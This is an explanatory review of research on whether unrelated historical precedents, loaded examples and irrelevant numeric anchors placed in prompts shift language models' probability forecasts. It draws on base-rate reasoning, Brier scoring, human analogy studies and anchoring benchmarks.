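# Do language models' forecasts shift when an unrelated historical precedent sits in the prompt?

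## Precedents, base rates and anchors: the background

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can estimate the probability of a future event. They base the estimate on everything in the prompt, the text they receive. A prompt often contains more than the question, such as news articles, the user's remarks or accounts of earlier events, and some of this material is irrelevant to the question.

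Suppose somebody asks a model for the probability that a new ferry route between two islands will close within a year of opening. They ask once with the question alone and once with a paragraph before it about the Titanic, which sank on its maiden voyage in April 1912, killing about 1,500 people. The sinking has no bearing on whether a ferry company will keep a route running next year. Suppose the model answers 15% without the paragraph and 30% with it. One pair of answers is not enough to show that the forecast has shifted, but if the gap recurs when both versions are repeated, then it has.

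A forecast is a model's stated probability or estimate for an outcome it does not yet know. A precedent is a past event that the prompt describes before or beside the question. An unrelated precedent, like the Titanic above, gives no evidence about the question. A loaded example is a precedent that somebody chose or worded to favour one answer. An anchor is a number shown before the question that may pull the answer towards it, even when the number is irrelevant. Few experiments have tested the ferry design directly on a forecasting model. Much of the evidence comes from similar tasks, such as deciding refund requests or answering exam questions, and applies only partly to forecasting.

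### How a model produces a forecast

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked fifteen models about next-day stock returns. Each prompt told the model that it was a probabilistic forecaster, listed sixty past daily returns, described one event, such as a return below a certain threshold, and asked for a single number between 0 and 1, to four decimal places. In the basic set-up, each question had its own session so that no answer could influence another. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four models whether late-stage cancer trials would run to completion, and required the last line of each reply to give a whole number from 0 to 100. The software read only that line. An earlier version had picked out numbers by their position in the reply and misread some replies that began with a trial code. A misread reply looks exactly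 like a shift in the forecast.

The same prompt can produce a forecast of 14% on one run and 17% on the next. A model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one. A setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) describes this randomness as a deliberate design feature, meant to keep the text from becoming repetitive. Some providers do not offer the temperature setting, and turning it down to zero does not fully remove the randomness. *MARO* (2026), a paper on question answering over Korean policy reports, notes from earlier experiments that outputs still vary under settings meant to be deterministic.

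Fezzi measured the noise by running the same prompts six times on 150 trials, and found a median standard deviation of about 2 percentage points for each of the four models. The median hides large swings in one of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On about a fifth of the trials its forecasts jumped between 0 and 100, although 43% of its forecasts never changed. Andrews and Sarkar got identical answers across five runs 95% of the time from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) requested three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses and found that roughly 96% of the variance was between responses rather than between repeated calls. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) reports that a forecasting system's standard deviation over five runs stayed below 10 points on 94–96% of 50 prediction-market questions. A standard deviation of nine points would meet that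 limit and still hide a shift of five.

Repeated runs make it easier to tell a real shift from chance. If a model's answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single answers has a standard error of 2.8 points, so a gap of 5 could easily be chance. Five runs of each version of the prompt reduce the standard error to 1.3, and a gap of 3 points starts to be evidence of a real shift. If the standard deviation is 10 points, five runs of each leave a standard error of 6.3, and even a 10-point gap is doubtful. For a model that flips between 0 and 100, a handful of runs is not enough. Alternating the two versions is also better than finishing one and starting the other days later, because the distribution of a model's answers may drift over time. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity* raises this possibility even for a fixed model and prompt.

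GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts hardly varied between runs, but they became measurably less coherent when Andrews and Sarkar inserted a remark from the user about having had coffee that morning. The probabilities the model gave for overlapping events were less consistent with each other. This directly tests the effect of irrelevant material in a forecasting prompt, but the remark was not a precedent, and a change in coherence doesn't show whether a forecast rose or fell.

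Averages over many questions can hide shifts too. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put long strings of meaningless pseudo-words in front of exam-style questions. The overall accuracy of gpt-5.5 changed by no more than 0.9 points on any of four question sets, because some questions became harder and others easier, and these changes mostly cancelled out. The average change per question, ignoring direction, was as high as 4.9 points in one set. Chance variation between runs makes this kind of average come out above zero even when the added text has no effect. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated a "noise floor" by drawing mock "before" and "after" groups from runs without added text and measuring the change between them. They subtracted it to get the 4.9 points. A study of precedents that reports the size of shifts without their direction needs the same correction.

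A precedent could also shift a forecast away from itself. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models borderline refund and warranty requests together with three past cases, a task similar to forecasting but not the same. In one request, an Airbnb guest wanted money back because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek approved it in three of six runs without past cases. It approved it in all six runs when shown three much weaker complaints without their decisions, and in none when shown three much stronger ones. Six Claude and GPT models showed the same contrast on average, by 13 to 41 points. Including decisions with the past cases could have the opposite effect, moving the model's decision towards them. Changing their labels from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 points. So the Titanic paragraph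 might conceivably lower the ferry forecast by making the route look safe in comparison, and an experiment that tested only for a rise would miss this.

### Base rates and how to score a forecast

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to the present one to learn from, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set. If 3 of 20 comparable ferry routes closed within a year of opening, the base rate is 15%. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues describe the common practice in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Forecasters take the base rate as their starting belief, then adjust it with whatever distinctive information they have about the case.

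A forecaster has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate a probability. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach pointed out in 1949, in a passage quoted in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), that one event belongs to many classes and gets a different probability from each. *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity* (Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, 2009) gives the example of an investor who wants the probability of a war in the Middle East within a year. The investor has to decide whether to start counting in biblical times or after 1945, and whether to include only countries of similar military strength. Requiring past cases to match every feature of the present one leaves no cases, while ignoring those features leaves a large set in which most cases are barely relevant.

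The standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, with an outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.15 that the ferry route will close scores (0.15 − 0)² = 0.0225 if the route survives and (0.15 − 1)² = 0.7225 if it closes. Forecasting 0.5 for every event always scores 0.25.

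The Brier score is poor at detecting shifts in forecasts. Suppose the right probability is 15%. Over many such questions, a forecaster who answers 15% will average a score of 0.1275, and one whom a shipwreck story has pushed to 30% will average 0.15. The difference, 0.0225, is the square of the shift, and it would take a great many resolved questions to distinguish it from chance. Comparing forecasts on the same question with and without the precedent is far more sensitive and doesn't require waiting for the outcome.

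A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 15% of the events it gives a 15% chance occur. This is separate from the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best of Fezzi's four models at ranking trials by their chance of completion, but its forecasts averaged 66%, while 75% of the trials were completed. Conversely, a forecaster who gives the base rate every time is well calibrated but does not distinguish likely cases from unlikely ones.

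Even so, a forecaster who always gives the base rate is hard to beat. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave models prediction-market questions with no news or other context. On questions that resolved after mid-2025, four Claude models from that year had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, against about 0.216 for the constant base rate. In Fezzi's experiment, DeepSeek did worse than the base rate, at 0.223 against 0.193, largely because it answered exactly 0 or 100 in 85% of the trials. A model that ignored every past case to avoid the misleading ones would lose useful information, because base rates are calculated from past cases.

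### How far a precedent should move a forecast

Gilboa and colleagues offer a reasonable standard for how much a precedent should affect a forecast. They define the probability of an event as its frequency in past cases, with each case weighted in proportion to its similarity to the present one. The probability is the total weight of the cases in which the event happened, divided by the total weight of all the cases. If every case has the same weight, the result is the ordinary base rate.

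If each of the 20 ferry routes has a weight of 1, adding one more case in which the event happened, with weight w, changes the forecast to (3 + w) / (20 + w).

| Extra case | Weight w | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The Titanic | 0 | 15.0% |
| A coach service that closed within a year | 0.2 | 15.8% |
| Another island ferry route that closed within a year | 1 | 19.0% |
| Whatever would justify a forecast of 30% | about 4.3 | 30.0% |

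The weights in the table are judgements. Somebody might give the coach service 0.1 or 0.4, but the forecast would still be between 15% and 17%. The formula rules out a large jump after one story. A model that moves from 15% to 30% has given that story the weight of about 4.3 full cases, and one that moves to 50% has given it the weight of 14. A large jump is even harder to justify with a bigger reference class. If 30 of 200 routes had closed, one more closure would raise the forecast only to 15.4%, and reaching 30% would take about 43 more closures.

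A comparable route that survived should also change the forecast, but by less than a closure does, because the base rate already made survival likely. One more survival lowers the forecast from 15% to 14.3%, whereas a closure adds four points.

A single case can sometimes deserve a weight of 4.3. The weights are relative, so a precedent much closer to the present case than the other 20 may count for several of them. An example would be the same company closing a near-identical route the year before. That weight would rest on a similarity that somebody can point to and defend, whereas the Titanic has no such similarity to the present case.

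A precedent deserves less weight than it seems to if the base rate already includes it, or if somebody picked it because it was dramatic. In the first case, if the prompt describes in moving detail one of the three routes that closed, the count is still 3 of 20 and the forecast should stay at 15%, although the detail may reveal something new about why routes fail. In the second, a person who goes looking for maritime disasters will find one whether they are common or rare, so finding one is no evidence about how common they are. Adding five more disasters from the same search would not correct the bias. Psychologists have documented since the 1970s that people, too, neglect base rates when they see a vivid or typical-looking case. Designers of forecasting systems evidently expect the same of models, since the instructions to agents in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a training and testing environment,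 recommend starting from the base rate to keep "a vivid but unrepresentative story from dominating".

*Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies* (Billot, Gilboa and colleagues, 2005) derives the formula mainly from two conditions. The order of the cases must not matter, and the probability from two sets of cases combined must lie between the probabilities that each set gives alone. The derivation applies to questions with three or more possible outcomes; Gilboa's group covered yes-or-no questions separately. Both conditions can be used to check a model. If its forecast is 15% with one batch of routes and 25% with another, then a forecast of 40% with both is wrong whatever the weights.

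With only one case on record, however, the formula gives that case's outcome a probability of 100%. Billot and colleagues find this result extreme and intend the formula for large collections of cases. Prompts often contain a single story and no base rate, so the other 20 cases have to come from what the model learned in training, and an experimenter cannot see how many of them the model uses. The formula also doesn't pick up trends, and it fails when past cases influence later ones. A simple count of wars, for example, doesn't account for governments learning from the last war or wanting revenge for it.

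### Two opposite errors

A model can err by changing its forecast in response to irrelevant material, as with the Titanic, or by failing to change it in response to relevant material. The second error can hurt its score more. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a case in which models forecast whether the Bank of Korea would hold its interest rate at 2.50% on July 16. Without a search tool, they extrapolated from a long run of earlier holds and put the probability of another at 60% to 83%. With search, they found a split committee vote, the governor's guidance and accelerating inflation, and every model lowered its forecast to 30% or less. The bank raised the rate, so a forecast of 83% gets a Brier score of 0.69 and a forecast of 30% gets 0.09, where lower is better. The earlier holds were genuine and relevant precedents, but the right forecast was far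 below the one extrapolated from them.

A test for only one of these errors cannot show whether a model has good judgement. A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on a test containing only irrelevant paragraphs, but it would have missed the Korean rate rise. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found something close to this in a similar task, where language models acting as safety evaluators kept most of their verdicts whether the added context was informative or irrelevant. A model that follows whatever it reads would also do well on a test containing only relevant news. The useful quantity is selectivity, which is how much more a model changes its forecast in response to informative material than to irrelevant material, and measuring it requires both.

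A model that responds selectively may still shift its forecasts by the wrong amount. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) measured how models revise probabilities after learning something new, using everyday examples in which human annotators had marked only the direction of the proper change. The paper therefore draws no conclusion about whether models update too much or too little. The right amount can be calculated for the ferry route because the reference class is explicit and the arithmetic is easy. Most real questions don't come with 20 comparable cases, and for those an experimenter can be confident about the right size of the shift mainly when it is zero.

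## Histories of triumph and disaster placed before a forecast

### Irrelevant comparisons and human judgement

Psychologists tested how irrelevant precedents affect people's judgments long before anyone could run such tests on language models. In *Seeing the past in the present*, Gilovich (1981) asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate hypothetical college players. Players whose descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position got higher ratings than the others. In another of the paper's experiments, 42 political science students read about a hypothetical international crisis and recommended how to resolve it. The account had incidental similarities to either the Second World War or Vietnam, and the students' recommendations differed depending on which war it resembled.

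People usually cite those two wars to support opposite policies. *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?* (Spellman and Holyoak, 1992) describes how hawks in the debate before the 1991 Gulf War compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler, who had to be stopped early, while doves warned of another Vietnam.

Neither of Gilovich's tasks was a forecast. A student might recommend intervention because the cues made a wider war seem more likely or because they made fighting seem more honourable, and only the first reason would involve a shift in a forecast. The samples were also too small to measure an effect precisely, though they were large enough to detect a large one.

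Spellman and Holyoak divide reasoning by analogy into steps. A person retrieves a past event from memory, matches its participants and causes to those of the present case, infers what will happen, and checks the inference against what they know about the present. Superficial resemblance strongly affects which event comes to mind, but after that people mostly compare causes and roles. A model given a precedent in its prompt doesn't have to retrieve one. If models otherwise reasoned in the same way, mentioning the Titanic would barely change a forecast about a ferry route, since nothing in the route's finances corresponds to an iceberg. But the coaches and sportswriters in Gilovich's study were also given the comparison, and it still raised the ratings they gave.

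Accurate information can influence which historical figures people match to present ones. In February and March 1991, Spellman and Holyoak gave 76 students in Los Angeles one of four short, accurate histories of the Second World War with different emphases. The students had to assume that Saddam Hussein corresponded to Hitler, then name the counterparts of President Bush and the United States. After a history centred on Roosevelt and America, 11 students chose Roosevelt and the wartime United States, and 1 chose Churchill and Britain. After a history centred on Churchill and Britain, 2 chose Roosevelt and the United States, and 11 chose Churchill and Britain. Other students gave mixed, multiple or missing matches. The other two histories were meant to pair Roosevelt with Britain or Churchill with America, but they mostly failed because students kept each leader with his own country. The students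 made no predictions, but predicting by analogy requires this kind of matching first.

In *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022) asked participants to make predictions about real events that were still unfolding. In the first two studies, participants read that either the harsh Treaty of Versailles or the appeasement of Hitler at Munich had helped to cause the Second World War. They then read an invented newspaper article in which the United States took a hard or a soft line in nuclear negotiations with Iran, and divided 100% among three things that Iran might do within five years. The researchers subtracted the percentage for military use of nuclear technology from the percentage for civilian use. If the historical lesson influenced the predictions, this difference should have been lower when American policy matched the policy blamed for the war.

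Among 132 students, most of them Belgian, the average of the group means was about 12 points lower when the policies matched, on the Iran scale of −100 to 100. The gap disappeared in a replication with 392 British participants. Across all four studies, which also covered the fight against Islamic State and the Catalan referendum, the average effect was 0.08 standard deviations, or roughly 3 points on the Iran scale. For people who knew less than most about the situation, it was 0.24 standard deviations, or roughly 10 points. Newspapers had seriously compared the Iran talks to both Munich and Versailles, so these precedents were related to the talks and some movement was defensible.

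### Six models and three histories

Softcoded's *The Next Big Thing is Me*, a newsletter article from July 2026, describes the language-model experiment closest to the ferry design. It gave six models some thirty pages of history and asked each what humanity's next great leap would be. One version of the history covered triumphs such as vaccines, the printing press and electrification. Another, of the same length, covered disasters such as Chernobyl, thalidomide and leaded petrol, and a third was half triumphs and half disasters. None of the versions mentioned AI. The article compared the subjects of the forecasts, their tone, the models' confidence and the historical examples they cited.

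These histories are loaded examples, since the author chose them for their good or bad outcomes. They are also not strictly unrelated to the forecast, because past technologies are some evidence about the next one.

| Model | Subject of the forecast | Tone and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | AI agents in nearly half of its answers | Rated the future "mixed" every time |
| Gemini | Crops after the triumphs, degradable materials after the disasters; AI in barely a fifth of its answers | No clear pattern reported |
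| Grok | After the disasters, the end of fossil fuels or of antibiotic overuse | Strongly positive after the disasters |
| Claude | Often AI; once, after the disasters, a crisis of antibiotic resistance | Darker and less confident as the share of disasters rose |
| Mistral | Artificial general intelligence, lab-grown food or circular economies, on nearly identical prompts | Full conviction each time |
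| Trinity (from Arcee) | Self-improving AI, then geoengineering, then a treaty on AI | Excited after the triumphs, grave after the disasters |

AI was the most common forecast overall. That is a sensible answer in 2026, and a model that gives it after any history may do so for good reasons unrelated to the history, though the author presents it as self-absorption. The models reliably dropped AI itself only after the all-disaster version, and even then most predicted AI regulation. Whether that counts as a changed forecast depends on how someone sorts the answers. Asking for a probability instead of an open-ended answer avoids this problem.

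GPT's forecasts shifted least. The author writes that its prediction never changed, although the phrase "nearly half" leaves room for other answers that the article doesn't list. Gemini followed the material most literally. After reading about early farming and synthetic fertiliser, it predicted cereals engineered to fix their own nitrogen. The author treats this as a sign of careful reading, but it could equally be the error the experiment was designed to detect, because a forecaster who takes a subject from those episodes is trusting whoever picked them out of all of history.

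Grok's forecasts moved in the opposite direction in tone from the history in its prompt, much as in the refund experiment by Yao and colleagues, where a borderline complaint looked weaker beside stronger ones. Claude's forecasts became more negative as the history did, and only Claude returned a flatly negative one. Its confidence fell as the proportion of disasters rose. A steady trend over three versions is somewhat better evidence than a difference between two, because chance alone would produce the expected order one time in six instead of one time in two.

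Mistral's forecasts changed a great deal even between nearly identical prompts, so much of the change was probably noise. The same may be true of Trinity, the smallest and cheapest of the six models. Its forecasts changed the most from one history to the next, and about half of its answers had broken formatting. The article doesn't compare the differences between versions with those between repeated runs of one version.

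It also names the model families without their versions, gives no number of runs, and describes no runs without a history. The last omission limits the conclusions most. If Claude's forecasts are gloomier after disasters than after triumphs, the disasters may have lowered them, the triumphs may have raised them, or both. All three versions were also about technology, so they may all have nudged the models towards a technological answer. The author advises readers to check whether a model would have reached the same conclusion "having read nothing at all". Runs without a history would be a good addition to the experiment, and anybody can add them because the code, data and forecasts are public on GitHub.

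A history of disasters changes a prompt's mood as well as its facts, and mood alone can change a forecast. *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025) describes a test in which a language model combined the forecasts of experts surveyed by the European Central Bank. The prompt opened by assigning the model a positive, neutral or negative outlook on the market. The positive outlook led to lower unemployment forecasts, and the negative one led to higher inflation forecasts. In the similar task of choosing under risk, *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that a mood unrelated to the decision typically had a large effect when it was in the prompt, and that milder wording did not reliably reduce the effect. So Claude may have responded to the disasters' gloomy mood, their content or both. Testing an equally grim history unrelated to technology, such as one of a medieval plague, would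 help separate the two.

### Guesses about why the models differ

Softcoded attributes each model's behaviour to its maker or its size. On this account, GPT was trained the most to give a single approved answer, Google's history in search makes Gemini attentive to the text, and Grok's makers wanted a contrarian. Claude was trained to take harm seriously, Mistral had less training of this kind, and Trinity is too small to hold firm views. The experiment tested none of these guesses.

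*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) gives the guess about Claude only weak support. Cho and Koshiyama asked 16 models for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, for the probability that it would fail. They call a model pessimistic if the two add up to less than 100% on average. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had totals below 100%, at about 95% and 92%. But this definition differs from the ordinary sense of pessimism, because it would include a model that gives success 70% and failure 15% while excluding one that gives success 30% and failure 70%.

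Cho and Koshiyama also added one encouraging or discouraging sentence to their scenarios, for example that a company's founder had ten years of industry experience, or no start-up experience. The average estimates after the two kinds of sentence differed by 25.8 points for Claude Sonnet and 20.5 points for GPT-5.4. This fits the finding that Claude's estimates moved more than GPT's, though the gap here is small. A founder's experience is relevant, so both models' estimates should have shifted.

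The evidence that larger models are less easily swayed is mixed. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) found that larger models tended to be less susceptible to eight cognitive biases. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 30 biases in 20 models and found no clear relationship with size. *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming* (2026) found the reverse in an experiment with irrelevant examples. Models read lists of numbers, some of them lucky numbers and others extremist symbols, and then chose guests for a dinner party. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 chose much the same mix of scientists, artists and heroes each time. The larger Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 drifted towards darker figures after the extremist numbers, Opus two to four times less than Sonnet. The smallest model may have been unaffected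 because a model has to recognise an extremist symbol before the symbol can influence it. A model's confidence in its answer also affects how easily context moves it, and may matter more than its size.

### A changed forecast and changed supporting evidence

GPT made the same prediction about AI after reading about triumphs as it did after reading about disasters, but supported it with different examples. After the triumphs, it compared AI with transistors, electrification and the internet, all products of compounding improvements. After the disasters, it compared AI with asbestos, leaded petrol and antibiotics, which spread because they were useful, before society understood the harm. Someone who saw only one of these answers would probably conclude that the history had shaped the forecast.

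The two explanations don't contradict each other. Asbestos and the internet both spread widely, so either can illustrate the claim that useful technologies spread. But if a forecaster would give the same answer with the same confidence after either history, the examples reveal little about where the forecast came from. Softcoded compares this to cold reading, in which a fortune-teller convinces a client by using safe guesses and whatever the client inadvertently reveals. That comparison may go too far, because it implies that the model had settled on its answer before it read anything. A model that weighed the history and found it too weak to matter could produce the same output.

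A model's explanation can also include important evidence that barely affects its forecast. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think*, a post by a company that builds AI forecasting systems, gives an example about European Union sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme. The EU Council had amended the sanctions in February, April, July and September 2025. A forecasting agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to estimate the chance of another amendment between October 15 and the end of the year, and it answered 95% on both of its runs. The agent wrote in its notes that the September package was comprehensive and might reduce the need for more, but it dismissed a long pause as contrary to "established patterns". The next amendment came in March 2026, so the forecast had a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible.

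In another of the company's examples, the agent gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would lose at least 8% of its value by the end of 2025. The currency had just fallen 6.5% in five days. The agent's reasons included an election six days away in which the incumbent was leading, though an incumbent's win would normally strengthen a currency. The peso rose roughly 10% the day after the election, and its loss by the end of the year was about 5%.

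The precedents in both cases were relevant. FutureSearch found the cases by looking through failed forecasts, so they don't show how often this happens. The company's impression is that its agents more often trust past patterns too much than too little, but it gives no count. The cases do show that an agent can mention a fact in its reasons without giving it the proper weight in the probability.

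A shift in a forecast is hardest to notice when the explanation doesn't mention the precedent. If the Titanic paragraph raised the ferry forecast from 15% to 30%, the model might still write only about fuel prices and tourist numbers, and nothing in its answer would look odd. An experimenter who scored only the explanations would miss this shift, and would also count GPT as strongly influenced by the histories even though its forecast hadn't changed. Anyone who acts on the probability needs to compare the forecasts made with and without the precedent. The explanations also matter, because people use them to decide how far to trust the number.

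### When the estimates move together

Bojić (2026), in *Does the story you hand an AI decide its answer?*, had two language models estimate the chance of collapse for 20 invented nations. Because the nations were fictional, the models could not recall their fates. The models used four theories of history as rival forecasting methods and produced 600 forecasts in all. Changing the theory moved the estimates as a group but hardly changed the ranking of the nations (correlation 0.98). Seven verdicts flipped towards collapse and none flipped away from it.

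A theory of history is a method of reasoning, not a precedent, so this evidence comes from a similar task. It is also limited. Bojić, a communication scientist at the University of Belgrade, has published a summary of the experiment, but the publications on Bojić's website in August 2026 did not include a full paper on it.

If the pattern holds, it would change some practical decisions. Suppose a gloomy text raises a model's estimates for three countries from 10%, 20% and 40% to 25%, 35% and 55%. An aid agency that can help only the country most at risk would still choose the same one. But a bank that leaves any country with a risk above 30% would leave two countries instead of one, and an insurer that sets premiums in proportion to risk would charge the safest country two and a half times as much. The correlation between the old and new estimates is 1, because adding the same amount to every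 estimate does not affect correlation.

The ranking is reliably preserved only if every country's prompt includes the same text. If only the first country's prompt includes the gloomy history, that country's 25% overtakes the second country's unshifted 20%. An analyst can easily make this mistake when comparing forecasts from conversations that each contain different background reading.

The correlation can be high even when the shift differs in size from one forecast to another. Halving every estimate also leaves the correlation at 1, although it takes 5 points off the lowest estimate and 20 off the highest. Subtracting one fixed number from all the forecasts would not correct this, so anyone adjusting them would have to measure the shift separately for low and high risks.

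### One precedent before a probability question

No published experiment appears to have compared a model's answers to a probability question with and without a single unrelated precedent placed before it. In the nearest controlled test, part of their work on cognitive biases, Malberg and colleagues looked for the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event more likely when examples of it come easily to mind. The model estimates the probability of an outcome by choosing from eleven options between 0% and 100%, and in a separate call it answers the same question with a recent example of that outcome added. GPT-4o filled in the details for 200 management scenarios five times each, which gave 1,000 pairs of prompts.

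For each pair, the score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, and it is positive if the example raised the estimate. GPT-4o averaged 0.13. A move from 60% to 70% scores 0.14, so moving up one step on every question would produce roughly this average, though larger moves on fewer questions could too. The answer options are ten points apart, so the test can't measure a 3-point shift on any one question.

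The added example showed the same outcome the model had to forecast, so a small rise was justified, as it was for one more ferry route that closed. A score above zero therefore isn't proof that the model made a mistake, and it doesn't measure the effect of an unrelated event. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

The design would need only modest changes to test this directly. An unrelated event, such as a shipwreck before a question about a product launch, would replace the recent example, and the model would answer in whole percentage points. A neutral paragraph of the same length would be a further control, because the meaningless pseudo-words that Zhang and colleagues added changed answers. The test should also include some relevant precedents, such as the 1970s for the inflation surge of 2021, to measure whether the model shifts its forecast only when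 it should.

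## Irrelevant numbers placed before a question

### The classic experiment and the anchoring index

A number's effect on estimates is easier to measure than a story's, because an experimenter can change the number by a known amount and measure how much the estimates shift. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at 10 or 65. Participants judged whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

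The anchoring index is the gap between the two answers divided by the gap between the two anchors. In the wheel experiment, the answers differ by 20 points and the anchors by 55, so the index is 0.36. It would be 0 if the wheel had no effect and 1 if the answers were as far apart as the anchors.

People can easily misjudge some quantities by a factor of ten. For these it makes more sense to compare logarithms, which treat an answer of double the truth and an answer of half the truth as equally wrong. The formula becomes:

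index = [ln(answer after high anchor) − ln(answer after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

Suppose the true value is 100 and the anchors are 150 and 67, each off by a factor of 1.5. The gap between the answers is divided by 0.806, the difference between the anchors' natural logarithms (5.011 and 4.205).

| Answer after 150 | Answer after 67 | Gap between the logarithms | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
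| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 122 | 82 | 0.397 | 0.5 |
| 150 | 67 | 0.806 | 1 |
| 180 | 120 | 0.405 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 2.303 | 2.9 |

The index measures only how far the anchors push the answers apart. Answers of 180 and 120 give the same index as 122 and 82, although 180 and 120 are both too high, and a model can get a perfect 0 by giving the same wrong answer twice. The index can also go well above 1. When the anchors are this close together, a single wild guess such as 1,000 produces an index of nearly 3, and a few such guesses can dominate an average.

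Even a low index can mean a large shift in a probability forecast. If one prompt mentions 10% and another mentions 90%, an index of 0.1 means the two forecasts differ by 8 percentage points.

### Which numbers influence people

Anchoring replicates well in people when the question connects the number to the quantity being estimated. The Many Labs project, published in 2014, repeated well-known psychology experiments with about 5,000 participants. For anchoring, participants saw a true upper or lower limit, for example on the population of Chicago, before giving an estimate. The limits clearly affected estimates on the project's four questions.

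Numbers that simply appear near a question affect people's answers less reliably. Critcher and Gilovich reported in 2008 that people's forecasts of a new phone's regional sales differed depending on whether the phone was called P17 or P97. A much larger replication found no effect. These studies are about the closest that research on people comes to testing forecasts made with an irrelevant number nearby.

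The evidence on prices is mixed. In a 2003 experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 55 business students considered paying a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number for products such as a bottle of wine. Students with higher digits then offered more. A similar Swedish experiment found much the same effect, but two later experiments, in which the experimenters rolled dice in front of the participants to set the price, found no effect. Perhaps people discount a number when they can see that it is random. But participants in the dice experiments were also selling something instead of buying it, so the dice may not explain the different results.

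### How often language models follow an anchor

Early experiments found that anchors influenced language models too. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) compared the answers that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave after high and low hints. The answer was higher after the higher hint in 151 of 162 comparisons. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found a median shift of about 7 percentage points across six small models, including GPT-2. The paper compares this with the 20-point shift in the wheel of fortune experiment, with the caveat that the human figure comes from a single question.

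*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) introduced SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 drafted the questions. People then filtered them, looked up the true values and tried to keep only questions that the models could not answer from memory.

Sixty of the questions use a comparison, as the wheel experiment did. For example, the model has to say whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords and then estimate the number. The other 40 begin with an unrelated remark. In one, the model reads that a slot machine stopped on 114 and then has to estimate the weight of a pelican in kilograms.

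Huang and colleagues asked most of the models each comparison question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one. They collected only 30 samples per question from Qwen3-235B to save money. They counted a question as anchored if the difference between the high-anchor and low-anchor answers was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4. They chose that threshold because human experiments usually give an index of 0.4 to 0.6. The remarks have no matching high and low versions, so the researchers compared answers with and without the remark, and required a significant difference and an average change of more than 20%.

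| Model | Anchored by a comparison | Anchored by a remark | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 50.0% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

These are five of the eleven models, including those with the highest and lowest totals. The remarks are the better test of irrelevant material. Someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords probably has a reason for picking that number, so a model that moves partway towards it may be making a sensible guess about the questioner. A remark about a slot machine gives no information about a pelican's weight. On the remarks, the stronger models did much better than the small ones, and Qwen3-235B was anchored on only 2 of 40 questions. A significance test at the usual 5% level would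 flag about that many by chance, although the 20% requirement should remove some of the false alarms.

The cut-offs also hide smaller effects. With anchors of 10% and 90%, an index of 0.3 would mean the forecast moved by 24 points, but SynAnchors would still count the question as not anchored. The measure for remarks also doesn't record direction, so an answer that moved away from 114 would count the same as one that moved towards it.

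### Whether reasoning helps

The two reasoning models had the lowest totals in SynAnchors, and Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning offers some protection against anchoring. The comparison is weak, because these models also differ from the others in size and training. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, had a total only 2.3 points higher than DeepSeek-R1's. They also found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor less often in its reasoning on questions where anchoring was mild. Other considerations may have diluted the anchor, or the model's answers to those questions may have been less uncertain to begin with, so that its reasoning did not need to address the number.

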